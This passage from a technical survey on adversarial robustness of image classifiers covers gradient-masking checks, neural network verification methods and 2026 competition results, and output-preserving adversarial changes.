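- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than one with full access to the network.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
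- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The third sign applies directly to minimum-norm attacks, which set no limit on the perturbation's size. If such an attack finds no adversarial example for an input, a better attack is needed, and it would be a mistake to record a large distance for that input. RobustBench uses a version of the second sign and flags a defence when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

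Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of checking into six automatic tests. Two of them look at the network before the attack runs. One checks whether the gradient is zero or cannot be computed. The other samples 100 points within a distance of 0.001 and checks whether the loss varies by 10% or more on average, a sign of noisy gradients. The remaining four look at the attack itself:

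- It passed through an adversarial example but returned a different, harmless point. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries.
- Its loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps.
- It fooled a simplified stand-in for the network but not the network itself.
- It failed even with no limit on the perturbation.

Each test has a suggested repair, such as running more steps or using a different loss. Pintor and colleagues applied the repairs to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

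| Defence | Original evaluation | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all (noisy loss) | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression of inputs | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
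| Extra class for suspicious inputs | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Which loss works depends on the defence. DLR broke distillation, which cross-entropy could not, but did badly against the detector, which cross-entropy almost broke. Using the better loss for each defence would have exposed four of the seven almost completely. The other three required changes to the attack to handle their random, noisy or non-differentiable parts.

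The tests also cast doubt on the robust accuracy measured for six recent defences. On each, APGD with no limit on the perturbation failed on at least two of the ten images tested. It failed on all ten only for a defence by Stutz and colleagues, for which APGD had measured a robust accuracy of 90%. When Scionis and colleagues later tested a network by Stutz, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same budget, though the version of the network or the rules of the test may have differed. For the other five defences, the failures show that APGD was not working as well as it could, but not how much too high the measured accuracy was.

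*Auto-ART* combines three warning signals, including disagreement between attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't, and the combination detected masking more often than any single signal. Passing such tests is only weak evidence that a network is free of masking. Pintor and colleagues compare their tests to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against treating the five signs as a conclusive test and presents a counterexample in which the checklist fails to rule out masking as the main source of a network's apparent robustness.

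## How can a radius be proved safe?

Proving a lower bound on r* requires an argument that covers the whole ball. However many attacks fail, that does not prove the bound. Quick methods of proof often certify a radius far below r*, while exact methods can take exponential time.

### Why exact answers can take exponential time

A ReLU is either active, when its output equals its input, or inactive, when its output is zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the lowest value of the objective. But the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, have 300 ReLUs each, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of states. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may end up trying all of them.

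Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A harmful perturbation is easy to check once someone has found it, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, without exponential time in the worst case. One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The network adds up two kinds of penalty:

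- For the clause above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only combination that breaks the clause. It is 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones.
- For each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The total can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always verify such networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

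NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are manageable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks built in much this way from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing programs solved all of them.

Reluplex, the verifier that Carlini and colleagues used to check their attack, extends the simplex method for linear programming and puts off splitting into cases for as long as possible. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), it always keeps a value for every variable, even if some values violate a constraint, and repairs the violated ReLUs one at a time. If necessary, it splits the problem in two, with one subproblem for each state of a ReLU, and its running time is still exponential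 in the worst case.

### Bounding the slope

A much quicker proof uses only the slope of the objective. Suppose the gradient of g, measured in the dual norm, is never larger than L within a distance R of x. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the objective then falls by at most L per unit of distance:

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is at least τ when ‖δ‖ ≤ (g(x) − τ)/L. The argument works only where the bound L holds, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and (g(x) − τ)/L. A function whose slope is bounded in this way is called Lipschitz, and L is a Lipschitz constant.

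Hein and Andriushchenko proved the version for several classes and chose R to make the certified radius as large as possible. The choice of R matters. For example, the ellipse objective g = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂² equals 3 at (1, 0), and its steepest slope within a distance R of that point is 8√(1/15 + R²) for any R above 1/15.

| R | Steepest slope within R | 3 / slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
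| 0.3 | 3.17 | 0.947 | 0.3 |
| 0.586 | 5.12 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 8.26 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

The best certified radius is 0.586, below the true radius of 0.816. No radius could be certified with a single bound on the slope for the whole plane, because this objective gets steeper without limit.

Hein and Andriushchenko make a similar case against global constants for real classifiers. An ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes abruptly between them, so its global constant reflects only the abrupt changes. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. They also bound the slope of the difference between two class scores. This slope can be small even if both scores are steep, because the difference stays the same when the scores rise together. For neural networks, they derived the bound only for networks with one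 hidden layer. With more layers, the computation has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

CLEVER avoids that computation by sampling. It calculates the gradient at many random points in the ball, takes the largest slope in each batch, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima to estimate the steepest slope in the ball. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Suppose the slope is 10 in one millionth of the ball and 2 elsewhere. Then 10,000 random points have a 99% chance of missing the steep part, in which case the estimated radius would be about five times too large.

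Gradient masking makes the error worse. If a network rounds its inputs first, the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER puts no limit on the radius, however close the boundary is. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which do not saturate as softmax probabilities do, and that sampling widely should reach beyond a small region with masked gradients. It concedes that layers such as rounding need separate treatment. These points make large errors less likely, but the estimate is still not a proof.

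### Bounding each layer

Bound propagation produces real proofs and scales to large networks. It starts from the range of allowed inputs and works out what ranges the later layers can take. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and the objective

g = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with x = (0, 0), τ = 0 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the calculation goes as follows:

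1. Both inputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3.
2. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore lie between −0.6 and 0.6.
3. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.6.
4. So g is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The proof fails even though the budget is safe, because interval bounds allow both ReLUs to reach 0.6 at once. The first actually reaches 0.6 only when x₂ = 0.3, and the second only when x₂ = −0.3.

CROWN keeps track of such connections. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it, and expresses the bounds in terms of the original inputs. For an input z between −0.6 and 0.6, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and is 0.5z + 0.3. Adding the lines for both ReLUs gives

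0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 = x₁ + 0.6.

The second input cancels out. The sum is at most 0.9, so g is at least 0.1 and the budget of 0.3 is safe.

In a deeper network, CROWN first bounds the inputs to the earlier ReLUs, since the lines depend on those bounds. It then works backward through the layers until the linear bound on the output is written in terms of the original inputs. When z can have either sign, the lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the highest guaranteed lower bound on g, whereas an attack searches for a perturbation that lowers g itself. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can only leave the bound looser.

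### Splitting the problem into cases

At a budget of 0.4, the same calculation with lines guarantees only that g is at least −0.2. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting on the state of a ReLU, as follows:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is zero, and the line for the second gives g ≥ 0.2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals its input. The guaranteed value is still −0.2, so this case needs another split.
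- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 as well, then g = 1 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.2.
- If instead x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then g = 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.2.

Every case left after the splits has a positive bound, so the budget is safe. In this network, two splits are enough at every budget up to the true radius.

| Method | Guaranteed lowest g at budget ε | Largest budget it can prove safe |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 |
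| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 1 − 3ε | 0.33 |
| Linear bounds with two splits | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |

The last bound is exact, because the input (ε, 0) brings g down to 1 − 2ε.

A negative bound may be a false alarm, so a branch-and-bound program also tests whether the corresponding input actually violates the requirement. If it does, the search ends with a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, a program that first visits cases it has already split many times and cases with very negative bounds, since these are more likely to contain a counterexample. Ordinary branch and bound visits cases in the order they arise. On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster for MNIST and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10. The gain is greatest when a counterexample exists, because otherwise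 the program has to prove every case regardless of the order.

α,β-CROWN combines these ideas and runs them on graphics processors. Its β part carries the conditions created by the splits, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, into the linear bounds. Later additions tighten the bounds with extra inequalities (cutting planes) and extend splitting to functions other than ReLU.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

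A verifier checks one budget at a time, so finding a radius takes a bisection over ε. The procedure is the same as with an attack, except that only a proof may raise lo, which makes lo a certified lower bound. If the verifier runs out of time, neither end of the search interval moves. The search can continue with a smaller budget, but it may finish with a range of budgets whose safety is unknown. k-binary search is a variant of this procedure.

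The final lo depends on the verifier. In the small network, a bisection that tries a smaller budget after every failed proof converges to 0.25 with interval bounds, 0.33 with CROWN and 0.5 with branch and bound. The first two results are valid lower bounds, but reporting them as the radius would be a mistake.

### Searching for the nearest boundary directly

Mixed-integer programming finds the radius without a bisection. Cheng and colleagues used it in 2017 to compute maximum resilience, and the tool MIPVerify, from Tjeng and colleagues, uses it to find the nearest adversarial example to a given input. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the output h satisfies

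h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

If a is 1, these conditions force h = z. If a is 0, they force h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The solver minimises ‖δ‖ subject to these conditions and g ≤ τ, and for the small network it would return 0.5. The conditions are all linear under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, while ℓ2 adds a quadratic term. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no variable a, so tight values of l and u, for example from bound propagation, can greatly reduce the number of variables and the solving time. A solver that runs out of time still gives a proven lower bound on the minimum ‖δ‖, and an upper bound from the best perturbation it has found.

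A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides, and g is linear in each. GeoCert grows a ball around x and processes the sides in the order the ball reaches them. When the ball reaches a side shared with another region, GeoCert adds that region's sides to the list of sides to process. When the ball reaches a piece of the decision boundary, its radius is r*. Until then, its current radius is a certified lower bound on r*. In the small network, four regions meet at x, and under ℓ2 the ball first touches the boundary at (0.5, 0). The method's weakness is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

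Wu and colleagues replaced the continuous ball with a grid. Suppose that they know a Lipschitz constant for each class, and that the margin at every grid point is large enough to rule out a change of class within half a grid cell. Then no adversarial example can lie between harmless grid points. The distance to the nearest adversarial grid point is therefore an upper bound on r*, and it exceeds r* by at most half the diagonal of a cell. With 784 pixels and a spacing of 0.1, this maximum error is 0.05 under ℓ∞ but 1.4 under ℓ2.

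The grid is far too large to search exhaustively, so Wu and colleagues treat the search as a game. One player picks a feature, meaning a group of pixels, and the other moves one pixel in it up or down by one grid step. The players cooperate to find the nearest adversarial example. Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random games, gives an upper bound on its distance. A* search gives a lower bound by adding the distance travelled so far to a guaranteed minimum for the distance remaining. This minimum is the margin divided by the sum of two classes' Lipschitz constants.

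Both bounds improve the longer the search runs, but they can stay far apart. For one MNIST image, the reported ℓ2 bounds were 0.012 and 2.84, which differ by a factor of more than 200. Each step of the tree search took minutes, and steps of the A* search could take hours as the tree grew.

In a competitive version of the game, the first player instead picks features that keep adversarial examples as far away as possible. The result shows whether restricting changes to certain parts of an image would make it safer. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten features, the search found every feature vulnerable to ℓ2 changes larger than 1.75.

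### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed one, which many times adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input entry and returns the class the original network chooses most often.

Suppose the network chooses class A for a share p of noisy copies of x, with p above one half. How small can that share become when the input moves by δ? The worst case is a network that chooses A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, because there a shift removes as much of A's probability as possible. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To give A the share p, the boundary has to lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input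 towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves A with the share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Randomized smoothing returns the class a network is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Suppose the network predicts that class with probability p > 1/2 under the noise. After a perturbation δ, the probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This bound is above one half, so the prediction cannot change, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified ℓ2 radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

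Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method uses samples to find a lower bound on p that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies fall in class A, the certified radius is only 2.46σ, and with 100,000 copies it is 3.81σ. Increasing σ raises these limits, but more noise makes the images harder to classify.

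The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network might change its decision at a point very close to x, so σΦ⁻¹(p) is not a lower bound on the original network's r*. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed classifier, which needs many passes through the network for each decision.

### Regions that are not balls

A ball limits every direction equally, although a network may be much more sensitive in some directions than in others. For a linear objective with weights (1, 9) and a margin of 2, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.2, so a cube allows each entry to change by up to 0.2. A box that allows the first entry to change by up to 1 and the second by up to 1/9 is also safe, and its area is nearly three times as large. Bound propagation handles such boxes as easily as cubes.

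For text, a box can be built from the ways people reword a sentence. One set of problems in the competition comes from two text classifiers, one of which detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. They asked for a proof that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those versions. Of 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 418 safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample in such a box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

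LEVIS, from 2024, searches for large safe regions anywhere in the input space. One version moves a ball's centre so that the ball can grow until it touches the boundary in at least two places. The other combines many safe balls to cover more of the region. For the ellipse objective, moving the centre from (1, 0) to (0, 0) increases the ball's radius from 0.816 to 1, and the ball then touches the boundary at the top and bottom. Such a region shows where a network can operate safely, but it doesn't give the robustness radius of a particular input.

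### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but networks run on computers that round. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.9 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the extra digits. Suppose a network computes

g = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

In exact arithmetic this is x − 0.5, so g is positive for every x between 0.8 and 1. The computer gets −0.5 for all of them. The proof is mathematically correct, but the running program behaves differently. Ordinary networks have smaller rounding errors, which matter mainly when the guaranteed margin is tiny. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

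Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so two programs could both count as correct even if one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026, the perturbed input had to satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers recomputed the network's output with fixed software. If that output missed its condition by 0.0001 or less, the program still earned points, but its answer could not overturn another program's proof.

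Verifiers also have ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the competition in July 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues also entered a simple baseline in the competition, which ran PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so branch and bound matters much more for proving safety than for refuting it.

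The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
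| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, though some of those problems allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers are harder to bound. They were tested with an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255 and a time limit of 100 seconds. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets exclude cases that a simple bound could already prove, so α,β-CROWN would have settled a larger share of unfiltered images.

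Another program, ACT, reported all 200 transformer cases safe. This result is hard to check, because the designers had also removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded. A faulty program that always answered "safe" would have scored the same. On other problem sets, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

Verifiers can handle larger budgets when networks are trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN was tested on six such convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, at ℓ∞ budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of 60,000 cases (5%) undecided, and 14% on the worst network. At 8/255, the standard budget for attacks on CIFAR-10, the better of the two networks tested classified 57.2% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5% of images were both correctly classified and safe.

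Under ℓ0, the verifier has to consider every choice of pixels as well as every change to them. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. A linear bound can cover them all at once by calculating how much each pixel could lower the objective and subtracting the five largest amounts. But bounds that hold for all the sets together are often too loose, so *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem by where the changed pixels lie.

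Each case in FocusBranch requires at least a certain number of the changed pixels to come from a chosen group. Suppose at least two come from pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. FocusBranch can split this case into three smaller ones, requiring at least two from {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} respectively, because every pair from the original four appears in at least one of these groups. Once a group has only the required number of pixels, all of them must be among those changed, and FocusBranch splits further by specifying one more changed pixel. If the bounds still fail when all the changed pixels are specified, it uses mixed-integer programming. Before starting, it tests a sample of cases to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest.

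With five pixels and up to 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases safe, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. The networks were small, with 384 to 4,504 neurons, and classified digits or pictures of clothing. With six pixels, the share proved safe fell from 87% to 57%. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tried only three pixels and proved four of five cases safe.

For the digit and clothing images, the σ-zero attack ran first, and the FocusBranch verifier then checked only budgets at which the attack had not succeeded. Together, the two can sometimes determine the exact size of the smallest harmful change. If σ-zero changes the decision by altering six pixels, and FocusBranch proves that altering five or fewer cannot change it, the smallest harmful change is six pixels.

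## How large can a change be if it is chosen to keep the output the same?

An output-preserving change can be much larger than the robustness radius because only that one perturbation has to be harmless, rather than every perturbation of its size or smaller. For the ellipse objective g = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂², with the input at (1, 0) and τ = 0, the robustness radius is 0.816. The largest output-preserving change has length 3 and moves the input to (−2, 0), on the far side of the ellipse, where g is still at the threshold.

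### Moving at right angles to the gradient

An attack moves along the gradient because that changes the objective fastest. A change that preserves the output has to avoid that direction. The inputs at which g has a given value c form a level set, like a contour line on a map. Suppose γ(t) is a smooth path that stays inside the level set, so that g(γ(t)) = c for every t. Differentiating both sides gives

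∇g(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0.

Since γ′(t) is the direction of travel, the path always runs at right angles to the gradient. If the gradient is not zero, this rules out only one independent direction. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, which leaves 150,527 independent directions in which a tiny step hardly affects the output.

A step at right angles to the gradient keeps the output exactly the same only if the step is infinitely small. At (1, 0) on the ellipse objective, the gradient is (−2, 0), so (0, 1) is at right angles to it. A step of 0.1 in that direction lowers g by 0.04, and a step of 0.01 lowers it by 0.0004. Steps of the same sizes straight towards the boundary at (2, 0) lower g by 0.21 and 0.0201. The decreases from sideways steps are small, but they add up over hundreds of steps, so a long search needs some way to correct them.

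### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, built an algorithm on this idea. Level Set Traversal starts from one image, the source, and walks towards an image of another class, the target, while the network stays confident in the source's class. Let L be the cross-entropy loss for the source's class. With the settings for ImageNet, each iteration does the following to the current image x:

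1. Compute the difference Δ between the target and x.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L(x).
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along the gradient: Δ⊥ = Δ − (Δ·∇L / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L.
4. Move x by 0.01 Δ⊥.
5. Add a small correction against the gradient, which lowers L and so restores confidence. The correction changes no entry by more than 0.002, and the algorithm averages it over recent iterations to smooth the path.
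6. If the confidence is now more than 0.2 below its value at the source, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise continue, for up to 400 iterations.

Each iteration of the algorithm takes about as long as a step of PGD. The researchers ran it on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each, using a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (DeiT-S). In one case, the algorithm turned a photograph of a goose into what a person would call a Scottish terrier, while the network classified it as a goose with very high confidence throughout.

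The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the final image and the target, with entries between 0 and 1. It also gives the network's average confidence in the source's class. The straight paths run from the source to the final images. Each triangle has the source and two final images as its corners.

| Network | Difference from target | Confidence at source | Confidence on straight paths | Confidence in triangles |
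|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Avoiding the gradient barely slows the algorithm. In a separate test on the standard ResNet-50, the difference from the target was 0.141 after 100 iterations, then 0.052, 0.019 and 0.008 after 200, 300 and 400. A walk that ignored the gradient and covered 1% of the remaining distance per iteration would go from 0.141 to 0.052, 0.019 and 0.007. Removing the correction in step 5 left an average final difference of 0.093, presumably because many runs stopped early, but a correction one tenth of the usual size was enough to prevent this.

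Given these figures, the sources must have differed from their targets by about 0.39 per entry, an ℓ2 distance of roughly 150. The output-preserving change is therefore about that large, and its size depends mainly on how far apart the two original photographs were. The final image is also an ordinary adversarial example relative to the target, since it is a terrier photograph with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 3 that makes the network classify it as a goose.

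A targeted attack on the terrier could also produce such an image, so the new finding is about the path between the source and the final image. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of images with a standard targeted attack and found that confidence fell to nearly zero on the straight line between the adversarial example and a real image of the target class. With Level Set Traversal, confidence stayed high throughout the straight line from the source to the final image, although the algorithm may take a curved route. They describe the region of high confidence as star-like, with the source at the centre and an arm reaching towards practically any image of any other class.

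Each arm ends abruptly, with confidence falling rapidly if the line continues just past the final image. This is unsurprising because the walk has covered about 98% of the distance to the target photograph after 400 iterations. Another 2% would lead almost exactly to that photograph, which the network normally classifies correctly.

Adversarial training seems to widen the region between the arms, at least for convolutional networks. On the standard ResNet-50, 51% of the average triangle had a confidence no more than 0.1 below the source's, compared with 79% on the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the share was 81% for a standard network and over 99% for three adversarially trained ones. For the transformers, the share was lower with adversarial training, at 43% compared with 67% for the standard version. The final images also stayed farther from their targets on adversarially trained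 networks. That fits with a larger robustness radius, because the walk cannot enter the safe ball around the terrier while the network still classifies the image as a goose.

### Large changes without a target image

A search for large changes does not need a second image to aim at. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, reverse the usual attack by minimising the loss while requiring a perturbation of at least a given size. The simplest version is the iterated form of FGSM with the sign flipped:

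x ← x − α · sign(∇L(x)).

Each step makes the network more confident in the correct class, and the image drifts away from the original. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the network still classified nearly all of the altered images correctly at nominal sizes up to 16/255 per entry. At 80/255, the images looked quite different, and the network classified about 91% of them correctly with the best version of the method and 65% with the worst. Other networks recognised fewer than 5% of the heavily altered images, so the changes work only for the network used to compute them. A change may not reach its nominal size in a fixed number of steps, because later steps can undo earlier ones.

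The algorithm in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) enforces the size directly by pushing the image back out to the required ℓ2 distance whenever a step ends too close to the original, whereas PGD pulls a perturbation back into the ball. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the correct class with a confidence of about 1.0 for changes of ℓ2 length 16. Siedel and colleagues found harmful perturbations about a hundred times shorter on their standard CIFAR-10 network, with a mean length of 0.146.

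It is less certain whether people can still recognise these images. Borji used a second network that had played no part in the search as a stand-in for human viewers, and its accuracy fell to 48.5%. Random noise of the same ℓ2 length reduced it to about 15%, so the output-preserving changes did less damage than random ones. Borji attributes this to the search, which moves partly in directions that the network tolerates, and these are not the ones that destroy an image fastest. In a pilot study, five people also did worse than the network, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much.

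Borji then tried several defences, including an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy, and none made such changes harder to find. Resistance to small harmful changes was roughly uncorrelated with resistance to large output-preserving ones, but the search succeeded nearly every time, so there was little variation to correlate. The result still shows that a network can gain a larger robustness radius without becoming more sensitive to large changes.

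The size of a change can also be measured at a network's internal layers instead of in pixels. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free method for studying single units inside a network. It starts from an image that strongly excites a unit and changes the image as much as possible, as measured at a chosen layer, while keeping the unit's response. Maximizing the change in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Maximizing it at middle layers altered texture and colour, and at late layers it altered the viewpoint or the number of objects.

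### Changing the class without changing the logits

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues set out to change the content of an image completely while keeping every logit the same, not just the decision. An ordinary network discards information on the way to its logits, which makes it hard to work backwards from logits to images, so the researchers built a network that can run in reverse. It turns an image with d entries into d outputs, of which the first few are the logits and the rest play no part in the decision. Running the network backwards on the logits from one image and the remaining outputs from another gives an image with exactly the logits of the first.

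The linear objective with weights (3, 4) illustrates this if we add a second output, 4x₁ − 3x₂, which the decision ignores. Without the constant b, the input (1, 0) has outputs 3 and 4, and (0, 1) has outputs 4 and −3. The input with the first output of (1, 0) and the second output of (0, 1), 3 and −3, is (−0.12, 0.84). It is close to (0, 1) but has the same score as (1, 0).

On ImageNet, the combined images looked like the second photograph but had the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The reversible network was about as accurate as a standard one, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG-19. A gradient-based search on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced similar images with nearly identical logits, so the effect is not limited to reversible networks.

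Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and trace it partly to cross-entropy training, which does not reward a network for using further evidence once it can predict the label. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST digit, placed so that its position revealed the class. A standard network trained on these images made no errors on the training set but misclassified 74% of test digits when the pixel was missing. They also proposed a loss that trains a second classifier to predict the class from the outputs that the decision ignores, while training the network to remove class information from those outputs. In the missing-pixel test, this loss reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57% to 35%.

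### When the robustness radius is too large

Such failures are easy to find if the change can be any size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that any digit a network mistakes for an 8 counts as an output-preserving change to a real 8. They looked instead for changes inside the ball where a network is supposed to be robust. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist norm-bounded attacks were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

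For each MNIST digit, the attack finds the nearest training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moves the digit towards that image within the budget. It does not use the network. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the automatic attack succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand edits on 88%.

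They tested a defence with a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget. On the automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the certificate would lead one to expect. But it agreed with people on only 60% of those digits (63% by another count in the same paper) and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. Agreement would be about the same if the network never changed its answer and people changed theirs on 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The certificate is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that now show a different digit.

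Undefended networks make this mistake too, though less often than adversarially trained ones. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 33% of the images whose label had changed, and those of a network adversarially trained at the same budget matched on none. When Tramèr and colleagues limited the number of changed pixels instead, the undefended network's labels matched on 80% of such images and the defended networks' on between 27% and 58%. Networks trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often.

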